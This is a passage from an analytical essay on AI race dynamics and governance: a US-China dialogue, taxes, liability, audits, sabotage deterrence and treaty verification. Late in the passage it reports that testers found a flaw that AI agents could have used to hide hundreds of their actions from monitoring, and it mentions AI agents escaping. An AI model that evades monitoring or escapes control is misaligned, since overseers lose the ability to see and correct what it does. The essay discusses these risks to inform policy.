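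His competitors' response is harder to explain that way. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis all expressed support in September, though their companies had less to gain from preserving Anthropic's lead. However, expressing support required very little of them.

Other critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would apply to American companies whatever happened in China, so it is open to the objection Amodei tried to avoid, that Chinese companies could overtake them.

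### The White House accord and the dialogue with China

Trump did accept some oversight. In September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Audits alone do not slow anyone down, so Trump could accept them and still promise to stay ahead of China.

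A voluntary accord could work if each company mainly fears that the others will be careless, as in the assurance game described earlier. It would fail if a company could gain a lot by breaking it, because the only penalty is embarrassment.

The US government has also begun talking to China. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that in late September Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would also share methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He expected them to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

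Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and discussed AI, so the two governments had an exchange by the deadline. It is unclear whether their officials also held a separate session. The incident channel was still unfinished that day because the governments had not settled the details, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). President Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement probably requires little sacrifice from either side, because commanders already want weapons that follow orders. It doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, and Bessent said American laboratories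 still needed to keep their lead.

EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts Xi's public appeal for joint work on safety with Trump's opposition to any global regulation that might control AI. Xi's appeal is weak evidence that China would slow down, because the country that is behind has more to gain if the country ahead slows down, and calling for coordination commits it to nothing.

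The incident channel may be more useful than it looks. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-player race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Its four variables are the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. For some values, the leader pauses while the follower speeds up to overtake it. In the model, this ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, and cutting the follower's chip supply does not have the same effect. If the model is right, a detailed US report on how its AI agents escaped might restrain Beijing more than another export control would. But there is also less room for agreement in the model when the players value winning highly, and Trump has said in public that winning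 is worth everything.

### Taxes, liability and audits

If companies race for profit, a government can slow them by making the race less profitable. In the earlier example, a company could raise its expected earnings by 20 if it spent an extra 15 to make sure of leading, so both companies spent the money. A 50 percent tax on earnings would cut the gain to 10, less than the 15 it costs, so neither company would spend the money. But if companies can deduct the 15 before paying tax, as they usually can with business costs, the tax halves the cost as well as the gain, and both would still spend it.

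Now suppose each founder also values being ahead at 20, apart from the money. Going from an even chance of the lead to a certain lead is worth another 10 to each, and the tax doesn't reduce that. The total gain is 20 again, so both companies spend.

Liability has a different weakness, which is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose releasing a model early would earn a company 2 billion dollars but add a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster costing 10 trillion. The expected damage is 10 billion, so a company that had to pay for all of it would wait. But a company worth 1.75 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value on its first day of trading, has an expected loss of only 1.75 billion, so it would release the model. Liability therefore works better for ordinary harms than for the catastrophes that worry Amodei most. He wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care,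 even if they have followed every AI rule, but he agrees that liability alone is not enough.

Audits discourage carelessness by letting customers, insurers and regulators see it. They can also help when the motive is power. If a founder is racing because a rival seems reckless, a trustworthy report that the rival is being careful removes part of the reason to race. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. So far they seem to have less access than he promised. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies are withholding some of it to protect their intellectual property and because full access is expensive and annoying.

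All these measures need a government willing to impose them. A government that mainly fears China will see a heavy tax on its own AI companies as helping Beijing. So even if every company cared only about money, Washington could refuse to slow them down because it wanted power. Such a government would change its mind only if the limit also bound its rival, or if some threat made racing pointless.

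### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states deter each other from trying to dominate through AI by threatening to sabotage any state's attempt. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres.

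Hendrycks and his colleagues think this is roughly the situation already, because data centres are large, fragile and hard to defend. They want states to make the threat more stable by explaining how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities. This kind of deterrence requires neither trust nor a treaty. It is also meant to remove a project's positional value, since a state can't gain a lead from a project that its rivals will wreck.

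The main objection is that a state can't easily tell when a rival's project has become dangerous enough to attack. It would have to sabotage the project before it succeeded, on the basis of a guess, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. Suppose 2 percent of large training runs are bids for dominance, and a state's spies raise the alarm over 80 percent of those and 10 percent of ordinary runs. Only about 14 percent of the alarms would be correct, so a state that acted on all of them would mostly attack ordinary commercial data centres. If it waited for better evidence, it might act too late.

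Starting with mild sabotage makes a mistake less harmful, but the victim might still retaliate. It would also have a reason to hide its next project or spread it over many sites, which would make the spies' job harder. In the Intelligence Rising games, the possibility of attack did not stop the leading bloc from racing.

### What inspectors would have to detect

The alternative to threats is a limit that each side can check. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because no one could reliably detect underground tests from a distance. Amodei's model for a speed limit on self-improving AI is SALT, the American-Soviet talks of the 1970s that capped missile launchers. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, but satellites can't detect improvements to a program.

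Large data centres are the easiest part to check. If each advanced chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 125,000 American homes. Satellites can spot such a building and its power lines, and inspectors could compare the number of chips inside with manufacturers' sales. Smuggling chips or spreading a project over many small sites would weaken this check.

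It is much harder to tell from outside whether a known data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore require inspectors inside the building or trustworthy devices on the chips. For a waiting period like Amodei's, inspectors would also have to know when a model was finished, which computing jobs it then worked on, and whether those jobs were for safety research or for improving its successor, though the same experiment can sometimes do both.

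The inspectors would also depend on records, and an AI system might be able to keep its actions out of them. In October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI systems for safety, reported a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the testers had not verified this. Foreign inspectors would have less access than the company, so they could hardly do better at keeping track of its agents.

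China and the United States would be reluctant to give each other's inspectors even that much. The inspectors would see trade secrets and military work. They would also learn how close the race was, and in most versions of the *Racing to the Precipice* model, that knowledge makes teams more reckless. IFP recommends using the new US-China dialogue to start preparing verification methods, and having national AI institutes develop the technical tools. Starting now makes sense even if neither government wants a limit yet, because otherwise a government that sought one in an emergency would have no way to verify it.

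Inspectors would also have to detect cheating quickly. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for about twenty years, yet its rivals had little reason to regret their own restraint. Cheating on an AI agreement might give rivals reason for regret within months. Suppose the United States and China both freeze their frontier work while the United States is seven months ahead, but China secretly continues at its normal pace. If American companies need a month to restart, inspectors have about six months to discover the cheating in time for them to resume work before China catches up. If the United States cheated instead, its lead would grow from the first day, so China would need faster and more intrusive inspections than the United States would before it could safely agree.
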